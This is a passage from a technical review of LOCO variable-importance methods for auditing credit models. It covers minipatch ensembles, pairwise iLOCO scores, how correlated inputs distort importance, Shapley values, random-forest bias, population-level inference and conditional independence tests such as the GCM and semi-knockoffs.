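Choosing inputs uniformly at random can make the ensemble a poor predictor. If only five of 500 inputs matter and each minipatch has 24, about 78% of minipatches contain none of the five. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) addresses this by sampling in rounds. In the first round, every input has the same chance of selection. After each round, the algorithm calculates all the LOCO scores, shifts them to make them positive, and makes each input's chance of selection in the next round proportional to its shifted score. A cap on this chance, set at 0.9 in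 the experiments, ensures that some small models still lack even the strongest input. The intervals come from the last round.

In simulations with 200 cases and either 50 or 500 inputs, five rounds of this procedure gave lower prediction errors than LOCO-MP or split-sample LOCO in every setting. In many settings the ensemble also had lower error than the same kind of learner trained on all the data. Its 90% intervals covered their targets in most settings, and in almost all of them after an adjustment for error in the simulated targets. It also detected weak effects more often than the other methods.

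In one of the harder settings, the weakest useful input had a correlation of 0.9 with an irrelevant one. LOCO-AdaMP often gave the useful input an interval above zero, whereas the intervals from the other methods included zero. When Cheng and Zheng set that input's effect to zero, false alarms stayed below 10%. But this made both inputs irrelevant, so the result doesn't show how often the method would flag an irrelevant input that is correlated with a useful one.

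The guarantee is harder to prove here because the case being predicted has influenced which inputs the small models use, which the theorem for cross-validation doesn't cover. Cheng and Zheng show that removing one or two cases barely changes the sampling probabilities if there are enough cases. Their condition requires N to be much larger than a quantity that includes c raised to the power 8(T − 1), where T is the number of rounds. They consider this mild because c can be small, but with 15 inputs per minipatch and five rounds, as in their smaller simulations, that factor is about 10³⁷. The evidence for coverage in a real audit therefore comes from the simulations.

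The reduced model in LOCO-AdaMP also differs from the one the lender would get by rerunning the whole procedure without W. It consists of the small models in the final round that lack W, but their sampling probabilities come from rounds that included W. A rerun without W might learn to sample a proxy for W more often and recover some of the lost accuracy. Cheng and Zheng prefer their version because it isolates W's contribution to the ensemble that was actually trained.

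The sampling scheme comes from *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026), which uses it to select inputs, not to calculate intervals. Liu and Zheng cap the probabilities at 0.8 and select every input whose final probability is above 0.4. Their main theorems, which show that the method can find exactly the right inputs, assume that the inputs are independent. For correlated inputs, they analyse an idealized version in which one input determines the expected outcome and a second is merely correlated with the first. This version selects the first input at any correlation, even a perfect one, and drops the second if the correlation is below a limit that rises with the number of rounds.

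A simulation with 500 cases, 100 inputs and regression trees followed the same pattern. The real signal's probability quickly reached the cap at every correlation. The irrelevant input's probability rose at first, because that input could substitute for the signal in minipatches that lacked the signal. It then fell below the threshold when the correlation was 0.7 or less. An auditor whose named input has a correlation of 0.9 with income could not rely on this method to tell which of the two predicts repayment. If the correlation is perfect, no method can tell which one does from the data alone.

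Ordinary LOCO tends to miss a pair of highly correlated inputs, and this method is better at keeping both. In a data set with 71 samples of bacteria and 4,088 genes, Liu and Zheng selected three genes, including two whose correlation was 0.978.

### A score for pairs of inputs

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, remove inputs in pairs as well as one at a time. Let Δ(W) and Δ(Z) be the importance of each input, and Δ(W, Z) the rise in error when both are missing. Their score is

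iLOCO = Δ(W) + Δ(Z) − Δ(W, Z).

A positive score points to an interaction, meaning that the inputs work together. In the earlier example where default depends on having exactly one of two attributes, removing either attribute, or both, raises the error rate from 0 to 50%, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Little and colleagues read a strongly negative score as a sign of two important, correlated inputs that LOCO alone would miss. In the earlier example where W and Z are exact copies of a random yes-or-no outcome, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both raises the error rate to 50%, so the score is 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

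They tested this on linear data with one pair of useful inputs, correlated at 0.3 or 0.9. As the effects grew, the pair consistently had the most negative iLOCO score, but ordinary LOCO often failed to rank the two inputs highest, especially at a correlation of 0.9.

For an audit, though, the negative sign is ambiguous. In the two-input example, if both models are least-squares fits with plenty of data and the loss is squared error, the score works out as

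−ρ²(β² + γ²) − 2ρβγ.

With ρ = 0.9, β = 0 and γ = 1, this is −0.81, even though W has no effect of its own. A useful input and a proxy for it that has no effect can therefore look like two important inputs. The score can also be positive without any interaction. For example, it is 0.42 when ρ = 0.3, β = 1 and γ = −1.

Little and colleagues give confidence intervals for the score, using either split data or minipatches. For a pair with no interaction, the minipatch intervals covered the target slightly more often than the nominal 90%, and the split-sample intervals reached 90% with enough cases. Minipatches save the most time when scoring interactions, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 10,000 cases and 500 inputs, scoring took 194 seconds with minipatches and 5,481 seconds with splitting. With 250 cases and 10 inputs, splitting was faster.

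### Which deployed models the intervals describe

A minipatch interval describes a minipatch ensemble, so Gan and colleagues accept that one might call their method "not completely model-agnostic." If the lender's deployed model is a neural network or a single logistic regression, an auditor can still train a minipatch ensemble on the lender's data, but the interval then shows what W adds to the auditor's ensemble. The deployed model may use W quite differently. The interval measures population importance only under the conditions of Zhao and Williamson's theorem.

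The method suits an audit well if the deployed model is a minipatch ensemble. The auditor needs the training data, the small models, and a record of which cases and inputs each one was trained on, but no fresh cases and no retraining. The comparison also matches a change the lender could make in practice, which is to stop using the small models that include W and keep the rest.

An ordinary random forest is similar but usually won't work, because it draws a new random set of inputs at each split rather than once per tree. In a large tree, W will probably have been available at some split, so the forest may contain few or no trees trained without it.

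## How correlated inputs break the comparison

Every interval so far compares a model that has W with one that lacks it, but both models have Z. If Z carries much of the same information as W, the reduced model can use Z in its place. The excess error will then be small, however much weight the full model puts on W.

The two-input example gives the exact size of this effect. There Y = βW + γZ + ε, both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The best straight-line guess at W from Z is ρZ, which leaves a remainder, W − ρZ, with variance 1 − ρ². Splitting W into these two parts gives

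Y = (γ + βρ)Z + β(W − ρZ) + ε.

The reduced model has no access to the remainder, but it can learn the weight γ + βρ on Z, which includes as much of W's effect as Z can carry. Its error is then β(W − ρZ) + ε, while the full model's error is only ε. The mean squared errors differ by

LOCO importance = β²(1 − ρ²).

The table shows this importance for β = 1 and the number of held-out cases an auditor needs to detect it. The next subsection derives that number.

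| Correlation ρ | Importance of W | Held-out cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 143 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1,255 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

The full model puts a weight of 1 on W in every row but the last. If W is sex, coded −1 and 1, then changing a woman's entry to a man's moves her prediction by 2, whether ρ is 0 or 0.99. When ρ = 1, the two columns are identical and the data don't determine how the total weight β + γ is divided between them, so the deployed model's reliance on W depends on the training procedure.

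Verdinelli and Wasserman call this problem correlation distortion, because the score depends on W's relation to the other inputs as well as on how strongly the prediction depends on W. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), they had called it "correlation bias" and contrasted LOCO with the coefficient β, which stays the same whatever the correlation. Dividing the importance by the variation in the outcome, as Tibshirani suggested, doesn't help. With β = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.99, the outcome's variance is 4.98, so W's share of it is 0.4%.

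The formula is exact if both inputs are normally distributed and any relation between them is linear. For other data, a flexible reduced model may predict W better than a straight line can, and the importance is then even lower than the formula gives.

### How many cases the test needs

Let D = β(W − ρZ), the part of W's effect that the reduced model misses, and let τ = β²(1 − ρ²) be its variance. The excess error on one case is

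(D + ε)² − ε² = D² + 2Dε.

Its mean is τ. If D and ε are normally distributed, its variance is 2τ² + 4τ, where the first term comes from D² and the second from 2Dε. As ρ approaches 1, the mean shrinks in proportion to τ but the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to √τ, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation falls toward zero.

A one-sided 5% test has 80% power when the true mean lies 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors above zero. With m held-out cases, the standard error is √((2τ² + 4τ)/m). Solving for m gives

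m ≈ 6.18 × (2 + 4/τ),

which produces the last column of the table. The smallest figures are rough, because the excess error is lopsided and the bell curve describes an average of 37 such values only approximately.

The sign test, which tests the median, needs more cases as ρ rises. The excess error is positive in about 65% of cases at ρ = 0, 57% at ρ = 0.9 and 52% at ρ = 0.99. To distinguish these shares from 50% with the same power, an auditor needs about 70, 330 and 3,100 cases respectively.

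All these figures assume the best possible models, but real models also make estimation errors. Suppose an auditor trains both models by least squares on 100 cases, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.995. The population importance of W is then 0.01. The full model has two weights to estimate, which adds about 0.02 to its squared error, and the reduced model has one, which adds about 0.01. By the identity from Zhao and Williamson, the expected fitted-model importance is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0. At any higher correlation, the model without W predicts better on average, and testing on more held-out cases would only make this clearer.

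Liu and Zheng simulated 200 cases with 500 correlated inputs and calculated split-sample LOCO scores with the lasso. Half of the useful inputs had scores that were hardly distinguishable from those of the irrelevant ones. Liu and Zheng suggest two causes, the loss of data to splitting and the low scores that LOCO gives to correlated inputs, but their simulation doesn't separate the two.

### The interval still covers its target

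The confidence interval remains valid when inputs are correlated. With 1,000 held-out cases and ρ = 0.99, a typical 95% interval for the mean excess error runs from about 0.002 to 0.037 and contains the true value, 0.0199. In this example, the excess error becomes less lopsided as ρ rises, so the bell-curve approximation improves slightly. The interval for the median is valid for any distribution, so correlation doesn't affect its coverage.

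The available simulations agree, but they test this only in part. In most of the four settings Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated, nominal 90% intervals had coverage close to 90% or higher at every correlation. Those intervals target the average of the estimates, which may differ from the true importance. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) found that 90% intervals for LOCO covered the target in 94% to 99% of cases when the correlation between two of the ten inputs was 0, 0.4 or 0.8. They checked coverage only for the other eight inputs, which had no effect and no correlation with anything.

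When inputs are correlated, the target no longer measures what the auditor wants to know. At ρ = 0, a typical interval from 1,000 cases would run from 0.85 to 1.15. At ρ = 0.99, it is nearly nine times narrower and sits just above zero, so it looks like precise evidence that W barely matters.

Unlike the LOCO interval, an interval for the coefficient β widens as ρ increases. With 1,000 cases, it would run from about 0.94 to 1.06 at ρ = 0 and from about 0.56 to 1.44 at ρ = 0.99. An analyst can tell from the extra width, but not from the LOCO interval, that the data contain few cases where W and Z disagree and so provide little evidence about W's separate effect.

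A more sophisticated analysis of the excess errors cannot recover the missing information either. Suppose one lender's model has β = 1 and ρ = 0.99, and another's has β = 0.141 and ρ = 0. Changing the applicant's sex moves the first model's prediction by 2 and the second's by 0.28. But if D and ε are normally distributed, the distribution of D² + 2Dε depends only on τ, which is 0.0199 for both models, so an auditor could not tell them apart even with a million excess errors from each.

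### Many weak proxies

A correlation of 0.99 between sex and a single other input would be unusual, and an auditor would probably notice it. But the reduced model can use all the remaining inputs together, and they may predict sex well even if no single one does. For a linear model, Verdinelli and Wasserman show that the importance of W is β² times the variance in W that the best prediction from the other inputs leaves unexplained. If W has variance 1 and the other inputs explain a share R² of it, the importance is β²(1 − R²).

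Suppose every other input has a correlation of 0.3 with W and is otherwise independent noise. Any two of these inputs then have a correlation of 0.09, so an auditor who looked through the correlation matrix would find nothing above 0.3. The importance of W is about 0.50β² with 10 such inputs, 0.17β² with 50, and below 0.05β² with 200. A single proxy with a correlation of 0.91 would reduce it about as much as the 50 inputs do.

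In a case like this, looking for the proxy to remove may not help, because there isn't just one. Removing W and all 50 proxies together would measure their contribution as a group, but not W's share of it. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest building the group gradually, adding the most correlated remaining input at each step and recalculating the importance. In their example, the distortion became less severe as the group grew. But if W has no effect and one of its proxies has a large one, adding that proxy will also raise the group's score.

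### Dependence without correlation

Du and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Let U be symmetric around zero, let W = U² and Z = U, and let Y = βW + γZ + ε. W and Z are uncorrelated, but Z determines W, so the population importance of W is zero for every β. If γ = 0, W alone is enough to predict Y, so the importance of Z is also zero, even though the two inputs together account for everything predictable about Y.

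The score also depends on the training procedure. In the earlier example with W = Z², removing W would worsen the predictions of a linear procedure but not those of one that can fit curves. If an auditor replaces the linear procedure with a more flexible one, W's score can fall to zero even though the deployed model hasn't changed.

Strong dependence doesn't always cause distortion. Du and colleagues also simulated the reverse arrangement, with Y = 5W + ε and Z equal to 3W² plus noise. Z indicates how far W is from zero but not on which side, so the best guess at W from Z is still zero and the population importance of W keeps its full value of 25. In the simulation, LOCO gave almost all the importance to W. For a linear effect, the distortion depends on how well the other inputs predict the value of W, which neither a correlation coefficient nor a general test of dependence measures.

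For any relation between inputs and outcome, Du and colleagues write the population importance under squared error as

the average, over Z, of the variance of the best full prediction among cases with the same Z.

In a credit audit, this means comparing applicants who match on every other input, Z, and measuring how much their predictions differ because of W. If almost all applicants with the same Z also have the same W, there is little variation to measure.

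This form also shows how dependence can raise the score, as Verdinelli and Wasserman mention. Suppose age affects repayment only among self-employed applicants, who are half of all applicants, and that age varies widely among them but hardly at all among employees. Most of the variation in age is then among the applicants for whom age matters, so the importance is about twice what it would be if the same ages were spread evenly over both groups.

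### Why Shapley values do not escape

Some researchers have proposed Shapley values as a remedy. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, retrains after each addition, and records how much the error falls when W is added. The Shapley value of W is the average fall over all possible orders, whereas LOCO uses only the orders in which W comes last.

Each fall in error is a LOCO score within a smaller set of inputs, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores, as Verdinelli and Wasserman point out. When W enters the model before its proxies, it gets credit for the information it shares with them. Two earlier papers treated this as a solution to the problem of correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman, who quote both, agree that Shapley values spread credit among correlated inputs but doubt that this solves the problem.

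The comparison of the two measures covers four cases. Each case has d inputs with variance 1, which are either independent or exact copies of each other. The input W has coefficient β, and each of the other d − 1 inputs has coefficient γ.

| Effect of W | Effect of each other input | Inputs | LOCO | Shapley value of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | none | independent | β² | β² |
| β | none | identical | 0 | β²/d |
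| none | γ | independent | 0 | 0 |
| none | γ | identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

The last entry follows from Shapley's axioms but differs from the preprint by Verdinelli and Wasserman, which gives γ²d². Under one axiom, the values of all the inputs add up to the total fall in error. The identical inputs have a combined coefficient of (d − 1)γ, so this total is γ²(d − 1)². Under another axiom, interchangeable inputs get equal values, so each gets 1/d of the total. A general formula elsewhere in the preprint gives the same result. For ten inputs and γ = 1, the correct value is 8.1, not 100.

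An input with no effect of its own can still get a large Shapley value, which could lead an auditor to accuse a lender of using a column that its model ignores. The only input with a real effect can get a value close to zero if it has many copies.

With two inputs, the Shapley value works out as

½(β + γρ)² + ½β²(1 − ρ²).

W's Shapley value is half of what W contributes when it joins first plus half its LOCO importance. With ρ = 0.9, this is 0.595 if β = 1 and the proxy has no effect (γ = 0). If β = 0 and γ = 1, W has no effect but still gets 0.405. If β = 1 and γ = −1, W gets 0.1, because its effect and its proxy's nearly cancel and W alone predicts little of the outcome. So Shapley values can be low for an input that matters and high for one that doesn't.

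Simulations show the same behaviour. Du and colleagues generated 2,000 cases in which only one input affected the outcome, with a coefficient of 5, and a second input had a correlation of 0.8 with the first. For these settings, the formulas above predict a LOCO importance of 9 for the useful input, and Shapley values of 17 for the useful input and 8 for the other. In the simulation, the useful input's LOCO importance was much lower than when the correlation was 0.2, while its Shapley value was at least 16. The other input's Shapley value was clearly positive. In two nonlinear examples by Verdinelli and Wasserman, the Shapley value and LOCO moved in opposite directions as the correlation rose.

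*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) concludes that Shapley-based explanations "fail to serve their desired purpose in general." One of its objections, as Verdinelli and Wasserman report it, is that adding an exact copy of an input changes the Shapley values without changing the best prediction. A lender could easily hide a column this way. If W is independent of the other inputs, adding nine copies of it cuts its Shapley value to a tenth. A single copy is enough to reduce its LOCO value to zero.

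Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because with 20 inputs there are 524,288 subsets that W could join. Analysts therefore sample the subsets, but an accurate estimate needs a number of subsets proportional to the number of cases, which can mean retraining thousands of models. Many of these models lack most of the useful inputs and predict badly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman question why anyone should care how much W improves them.

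### Random forests can add a further bias

Verdinelli and Wasserman also found a problem caused by the learning procedure. They simulated an outcome with a coefficient of 5 for W and −2 for each of 20 other inputs. Every pair of inputs had the same correlation ρ. They divided the LOCO importance by the variance in W that the other inputs leave unexplained. In a linear model, this cancels the distortion, so the result should be the squared coefficient of W, β² = 25, at every correlation.

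With standard random forests, the estimate was too low, and it fell further as ρ rose. The fitted relation between W and the outcome also departed from the true straight line. Three R packages gave the same result. This bias adds to the distortion in ordinary LOCO, which at ρ = 0.9 already reduces the importance from 25 to about 2.6. By Zhao and Williamson's identity, a full model that has learned W's effect badly has a large shortfall, which lowers its fitted-model importance.

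Verdinelli and Wasserman attribute the bias to overfitting. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, describe another mechanism that may contribute. A decision tree chooses each split using one input at a time. If two positively correlated inputs have opposite effects, each masks the other's effect, and the tree understates both. In this simulation, the average outcome changes by 5 − 40ρ for each unit of W when the other inputs vary with it. At ρ = 0.5 the change is −15, so a split based on W alone reflects a strong relation in the wrong direction.

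Verdinelli and Wasserman avoid the bias by fitting a linear regression first and then training a forest on its residuals. This works well when the true relation is close to linear. But if the lender's deployed model is an ordinary forest, its weak response to W may be a real feature of that model, and an auditor who corrected the forest this way would be measuring a different model.

### A theory of collinearity

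Bladen and colleagues derive formulas for the effect of collinearity, the statistician's term for strong linear relations among inputs. They give each of p inputs its own independent component and then add Δ times the component of every other input. Δ runs from 0, for independent inputs, towards 1, for identical ones. On a square-root scale, the LOCO importance of an input with coefficient β is

β(1 − Δ)√(1 + c),

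where c lies between 0 and 1/(p − 1). With many inputs this is close to β(1 − Δ), a straight-line decline.

That decline is easy to misread because Δ is not the correlation. With 12 inputs, Δ = 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.93 between every pair. The importance on the square-root scale is then about 0.52β, which understates the loss because mixing the components also raises each input's variance to 3.75. On the squared scale, the importance is only 7% of what an independent input with the same variance would have.

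In their derivation, Bladen and colleagues assumed that when W is no longer available, the other inputs take over equal parts of its coefficient. They then guessed the formula for c by working back from the result they expected, and simulations matched it closely. The result holds without the guess, because its square is exactly β² times the variance in W that the other inputs leave unexplained, which is Verdinelli and Wasserman's general formula for linear models.

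LOCO is also related to the t-statistic in linear regression, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Bladen and colleagues show that the t-statistic equals √(LOCO importance) × √((n − 1)/noise variance), where n is the number of cases. For a linear model, LOCO therefore measures the strength of the evidence that W has an effect of its own, while the coefficient measures the size of that effect. When inputs are collinear, a large coefficient can have a small t-statistic. Under the same theory, a score based on shuffling the column without retraining follows the coefficient instead.

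Bladen and colleagues tested the formulas on data with 3 to 12 inputs and 20 to 2,000 cases. Linear models matched the theory almost perfectly, apart from an upward bias in small samples. Random forests followed the same trend less closely, with LOCO scores below the theoretical values when Δ was small and above them when Δ was large. Bladen and colleagues made all the coefficients equal and positive. Verdinelli and Wasserman did not, and in their simulation the forests' estimates were too low at high correlations. An auditor therefore can't assume that a forest's estimates are always biased in the same direction.

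### When a score of zero is the right answer

A LOCO score of zero can be defended even when inputs are correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman call LOCO's dependence on correlation "technically correct", since an analyst can drop W and lose no accuracy if another input is a perfect copy of it. They worry that a user will take the zero to mean that the prediction doesn't depend on W.

Du and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on its purpose. Someone choosing which inputs to collect or trying to shrink a model wants to know what each input adds to the rest. For that purpose, information that an input shares with the others is redundant, so a low score is useful. LOCO should therefore suit a lender deciding whether to pay for another column of credit data. But each score covers only one column, which is why Little and colleagues also remove inputs in pairs.

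The reply is sound for the retraining question. At ρ = 0.99 and β = 1, dropping the sex column raises the lender's mean squared error from 1 to about 1.02, and a LOCO interval correctly measures that increase. The increase is so small that the lender would have a weak case for calling the column essential to accuracy.

The reply doesn't help with the output question, because the deployed model still changes its prediction by 2 when the applicant's sex changes. Dropping the column may also make little difference to men and women as groups. If γ is also 1, the average predictions for the two sexes differ by 3.98 in the full model and by 3.94 in the reduced model, which puts a weight of 1.99 on Z.

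## The case for measuring what the input adds in the population

An importance score calculated from trained models depends partly on the training procedure. Zhao and Williamson estimated the importance of one input in simulated data with minipatch ensembles of random forests, using three settings for the number and depth of the trees. The average estimates were 0.054, 0.050 and 0.036, whereas losing that input would raise the best possible predictor's squared error by 0.071.

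Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, object that a valuable input can look unimportant because one algorithm makes little use of it. They argue for measuring population importance instead, which compares the best possible predictors with and without W. This measure stays the same when a lender switches software or the random split changes, so two auditors with different samples from one population estimate the same number. Like LOCO, it is distorted by correlation between inputs, and in the two-input example it equals β²(1 − ρ²).

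The auditor still has to choose how to score predictions, and that choice can determine whether an input has any measured importance. Williamson and colleagues consider four scores: the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain, a score based on cross-entropy, accuracy, and AUC, which is the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a random repayer. Suppose half of all borrowers are men, 20% of men and 10% of women default, and the lender knows nothing else about them. The most accurate rule is to predict repayment for everyone, which is right 85% of the time with or without the sex column, so sex has zero importance for accuracy. Adding sex raises AUC from 0.50 to about 0.60, counting ties as half, so its importance for AUC is about 0.10.

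### Cross-fitting and the speed condition

Nobody knows the best possible predictors, so the analyst trains flexible models to stand in for them. Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which for squared error works as follows:

1. Divide the n cases at random into, say, five blocks.
2. Train the full and the reduced model on four blocks and calculate the excess errors on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each block has been the held-out one.
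4. Average all n excess errors and calculate the interval Δ̄ ± 1.96 × s/√n.

The interval is computed in nearly the same way as for a single split, but it is now meant to cover population importance, so the imperfections of the trained models count as errors. Their effect is limited because the best predictor minimizes the loss, and the loss is almost flat near its minimum. Under squared error, a model whose predictions are typically 0.1 away from the best ones has a loss only 0.01 higher.

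The main condition is therefore that, for both models, the typical gap between the trained and the best predictions shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, which equals 1/√n, the scale of ordinary sampling error. If the gap shrinks any faster, the models' shortfalls become negligible next to sampling error. The score must also meet certain conditions. Accuracy, for example, requires that few cases have a probability very close to 50%. Cross-fitting removes a further condition that would limit how complex the models can be.

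It is doubtful that real learners converge fast enough. According to Verdinelli and Wasserman, the condition requires the true relation between d inputs and the outcome to have more than about d/2 derivatives, which means more than ten for 20 inputs. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that large neural networks and random forests are unlikely to meet the condition. The rates they cite for neural networks are slower than n^(−1/(d+2)). Even at that rate, halving the error with 20 inputs would take about four million times as many cases, compared with 16 times as many at n^(−1/4). Hidden structure in the data may make the problem easier, but Paillard and colleagues doubt that it helps enough.

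If they are right, the shortfalls dominate the error of the estimate, and an interval that accounts only for sampling error is too narrow. They propose averaging the predictions of several models and measuring the importance of that ensemble, instead of averaging the models' separate scores. Under squared error, the ensemble's shortfall is smaller than the average shortfall of its members unless they all make the same predictions. Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, add that intervals of this type can be unstable in small samples. They propose an iterative correction, but it doesn't apply directly to methods that retrain the model.

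### When the true importance is zero

An auditor who wants to know whether sex adds anything needs an interval that works when it adds nothing, and the ordinary interval does not. If W adds nothing, the best full and best reduced predictors are the same function, so their losses agree on every case and their excess errors have no variance. Whatever remains in the estimate comes from the mistakes of the two trained models.

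When the true value is away from zero, the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n and follows a normal distribution. When the true value is zero, according to Verdinelli and Wasserman, the error shrinks like 1/n if the true relation is smooth enough, and it typically follows a combination of squared normal variables. Near zero, its behavior falls between these two cases. Williamson and colleagues warn that a test built on the ordinary interval may then raise too many false alarms or hardly any, depending on the learner.

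Verdinelli and Wasserman know of three repairs, and they call all three ad hoc, including their own.

The first comes from Williamson and colleagues, who estimate the full model's loss on one half of the data and the reduced model's loss on the other, with cross-fitting inside each half. Each loss varies from case to case even if W is useless, so the difference between the two averages still follows a normal distribution. But the two models are no longer evaluated on the same cases, so the noise they used to share no longer cancels.

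Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) keep the cases together and add random noise to the estimate. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe them as choosing the noise level by permuting the data many times and looking for one that gives good coverage, which takes a lot of computing. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the randomness unnecessary and instead move each end of the interval outwards by the outcome's standard deviation divided by √n.

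Both repairs make the interval much wider. In the two-input example with β = γ = 1, ρ = 0.99 and 1,000 cases, the true importance is 0.0199, and a typical ordinary interval runs from 0.002 to 0.037. With separate halves it runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, and with Verdinelli and Wasserman's widening from about −0.07 to 0.11. Both repaired intervals include zero, so the auditor could no longer tell that W contributes anything.

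*Semi-knockoffs* tests these repairs on simulated data with 300 cases and 50 correlated inputs. In a linear setting, LOCO with separate halves raised false alarms more often than it should have, and the corrections generally left the methods with little power. The guarantees hold only in large samples, and 300 cases may be too few.

Williamson and colleagues also offer a test that may suit an audit better. The auditor chooses a threshold in advance, say 0.01, and tests whether W's importance exceeds it, so a trivial contribution doesn't count as a finding just because the sample is huge. The test still requires separate halves of the data because its null hypothesis includes zero importance.

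### Why no test of conditional independence is safe everywhere

For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, zero population importance means that W and Y are independent once Z is known. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that testing this is impossible without assumptions. If Z is continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution in which W adds nothing has at most a 5% chance of detecting dependence of any form, however many cases there are. By contrast, an analyst can test ordinary independence by shuffling one column, which gives a valid test with power to detect dependence.

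The proof encodes W in Z. Suppose Z is income, W is sex, and sex helps to predict default among people with the same income. If we change the tenth decimal place of every income to 1 for men and 2 for women, income determines sex, so sex adds nothing once income is known. But the new data are almost identical to the old, so a test that often rejected before will still often reject, now wrongly. A test could check the tenth decimal place, but W can be encoded in many other ways, and Shah and Peters show that every test misses at least one.

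There are two ways around this problem. If Z takes only a few values, the auditor can compare men and women within each value. This seldom helps in credit scoring, where hardly any two applicants match on 20 columns. The second way requires knowing the distribution of W given Z. An experimenter who assigns W at random knows it, but an auditor usually doesn't.

LOCO's guarantee still holds because it concerns two trained models. No ordinary learner would decode the tenth decimal place of the altered incomes, so the model retrained without the sex column would predict worse, and LOCO would correctly show that. An auditor would go wrong only by concluding that sex adds information. The intervals for population importance do support that conclusion, and the theorem doesn't apply to them because they assume that the learner approaches the best predictor fast enough. That assumption rules out data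 like the altered incomes, since a learner that can't decode the hidden digits never approaches the best predictor.

### A test based on two sets of residuals

Shah and Peters conclude that a tester must bring some knowledge of the data. Their own test, the generalised covariance measure or GCM, asks for it in a familiar form, as regression methods that predict well:

1. Predict W from Z and keep the residual, which is W minus its prediction.
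2. Predict Y from Z and keep that residual too.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each case to get R.
4. Calculate T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R) and compare it with the bell curve.

If W adds nothing, the products average zero. In the two-input example, the residuals are W − ρZ and β(W − ρZ) + ε, so the average product is β(1 − ρ²). When β is zero, the products still vary from case to case, so the GCM avoids LOCO's problem at zero importance.

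The main requirement is that the product of the two regressions' average squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. A good model of W can therefore make up for a poor model of Y. If both improve equally fast, each needs the same n^(−1/4) rate as before, and the same doubts about flexible learners apply.

The test can also miss dependence, because an average product of zero doesn't guarantee independence. If Y depends on W² and W is symmetric around zero, the positive and negative products cancel. They also cancel if being male raises repayment by one unit in half of all occupations and lowers it by one unit in the other half, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. LOCO with a flexible learner can detect both patterns.

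Zheng and Raskutti, in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods Through Relative Efficiency*, compute for each method the ratio of the score's standard deviation to its mean, which determines how many cases a test needs. For linear models, the GCM does better than LOCO whatever the correlation. In the two-input example, the GCM needs about 6.18 × (2 + 1/τ) cases for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, where τ = β²(1 − ρ²), and LOCO needs about 6.18 × (2 + 4/τ). The table gives the numbers for both methods and for the separate-halves repair at β = 1. All of them assume perfect models.

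| Correlation ρ | GCM | LOCO, same cases | LOCO, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 37 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 45 | 179 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 143 | about 1,650 |
| 0.99 | 323 | 1,255 | about 127,000 |

The middle column makes LOCO look better than it should, because the version it shows isn't a valid test of zero population importance. The GCM's advantage over the valid version is nearly four hundredfold at ρ = 0.99.

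For additive models, in which each input has its own curve, the GCM needs fewer cases if the curve for W is close enough to a straight line. Zheng and Raskutti also simulated a useful input alongside a proxy with no effect, at correlations up to 0.9, with 1,000 cases and three kinds of learner. The GCM found the useful input at every correlation. LOCO was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries, and neither method reliably found inputs that worked only through interactions. Zheng and Raskutti count the GCM as slower because testing p inputs requires training 2p models, compared with p + 1 for LOCO, but an auditor testing one named input trains two models with either method.

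The GCM gives an auditor a test, but its score doesn't say how much accuracy the lender would lose without W.

### A test that starts from the trained model

*Semi-knockoffs*, from January 2026, describes a method that works with any trained model and needs no held-out data. For each case, the method simulates two replacements for W. It predicts the first from Z alone and the second from Z and Y, then adds to each a residual from a randomly chosen case. The model makes a prediction with each replacement, and the analyst compares the two losses.

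If W adds nothing about Y, knowing Y doesn't help predict W. The two simulated values then have the same distribution, and each loss is equally likely to be the larger one. A sign test or a Wilcoxon test therefore applies. If W adds something, the second value contains information about Y, and a model that uses W tends to predict better with that value.

The p-values are exact at any sample size if the analyst knows the true average of W given Z and the true average of W given both Z and Y (for a sex column, these are probabilities). But an auditor who knew both would hardly need the test, since any difference between them already shows that W and Y are dependent given Z. In practice the analyst estimates them. *Semi-knockoffs* proves that, when W adds nothing, the gap between the two distributions of losses shrinks at a rate of 1/√n for a class of penalized linear predictors of W. Simulations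 suggest that the signs of the differences also behave properly, but this has not been proved.

Those simulations are encouraging. In one, which used a trained neural network, a useful input had a close copy with no effect of its own. With five random draws per case, the method had the highest power of those compared. On breast cancer data with an added useless input, it made discoveries while controlling false alarms.

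### When fitted-model and population importance agree

An auditor could ignore the distinction between the two kinds of importance if they always agreed. In August 2026, Zhao and Williamson proved that under squared error they agree in large samples if four conditions hold. Both trained models must approach the best predictors faster than n^(−1/4), their excess errors must approach those of the best predictors, each method's own requirements must be met, and the excess errors of the best predictors must vary from case to case.

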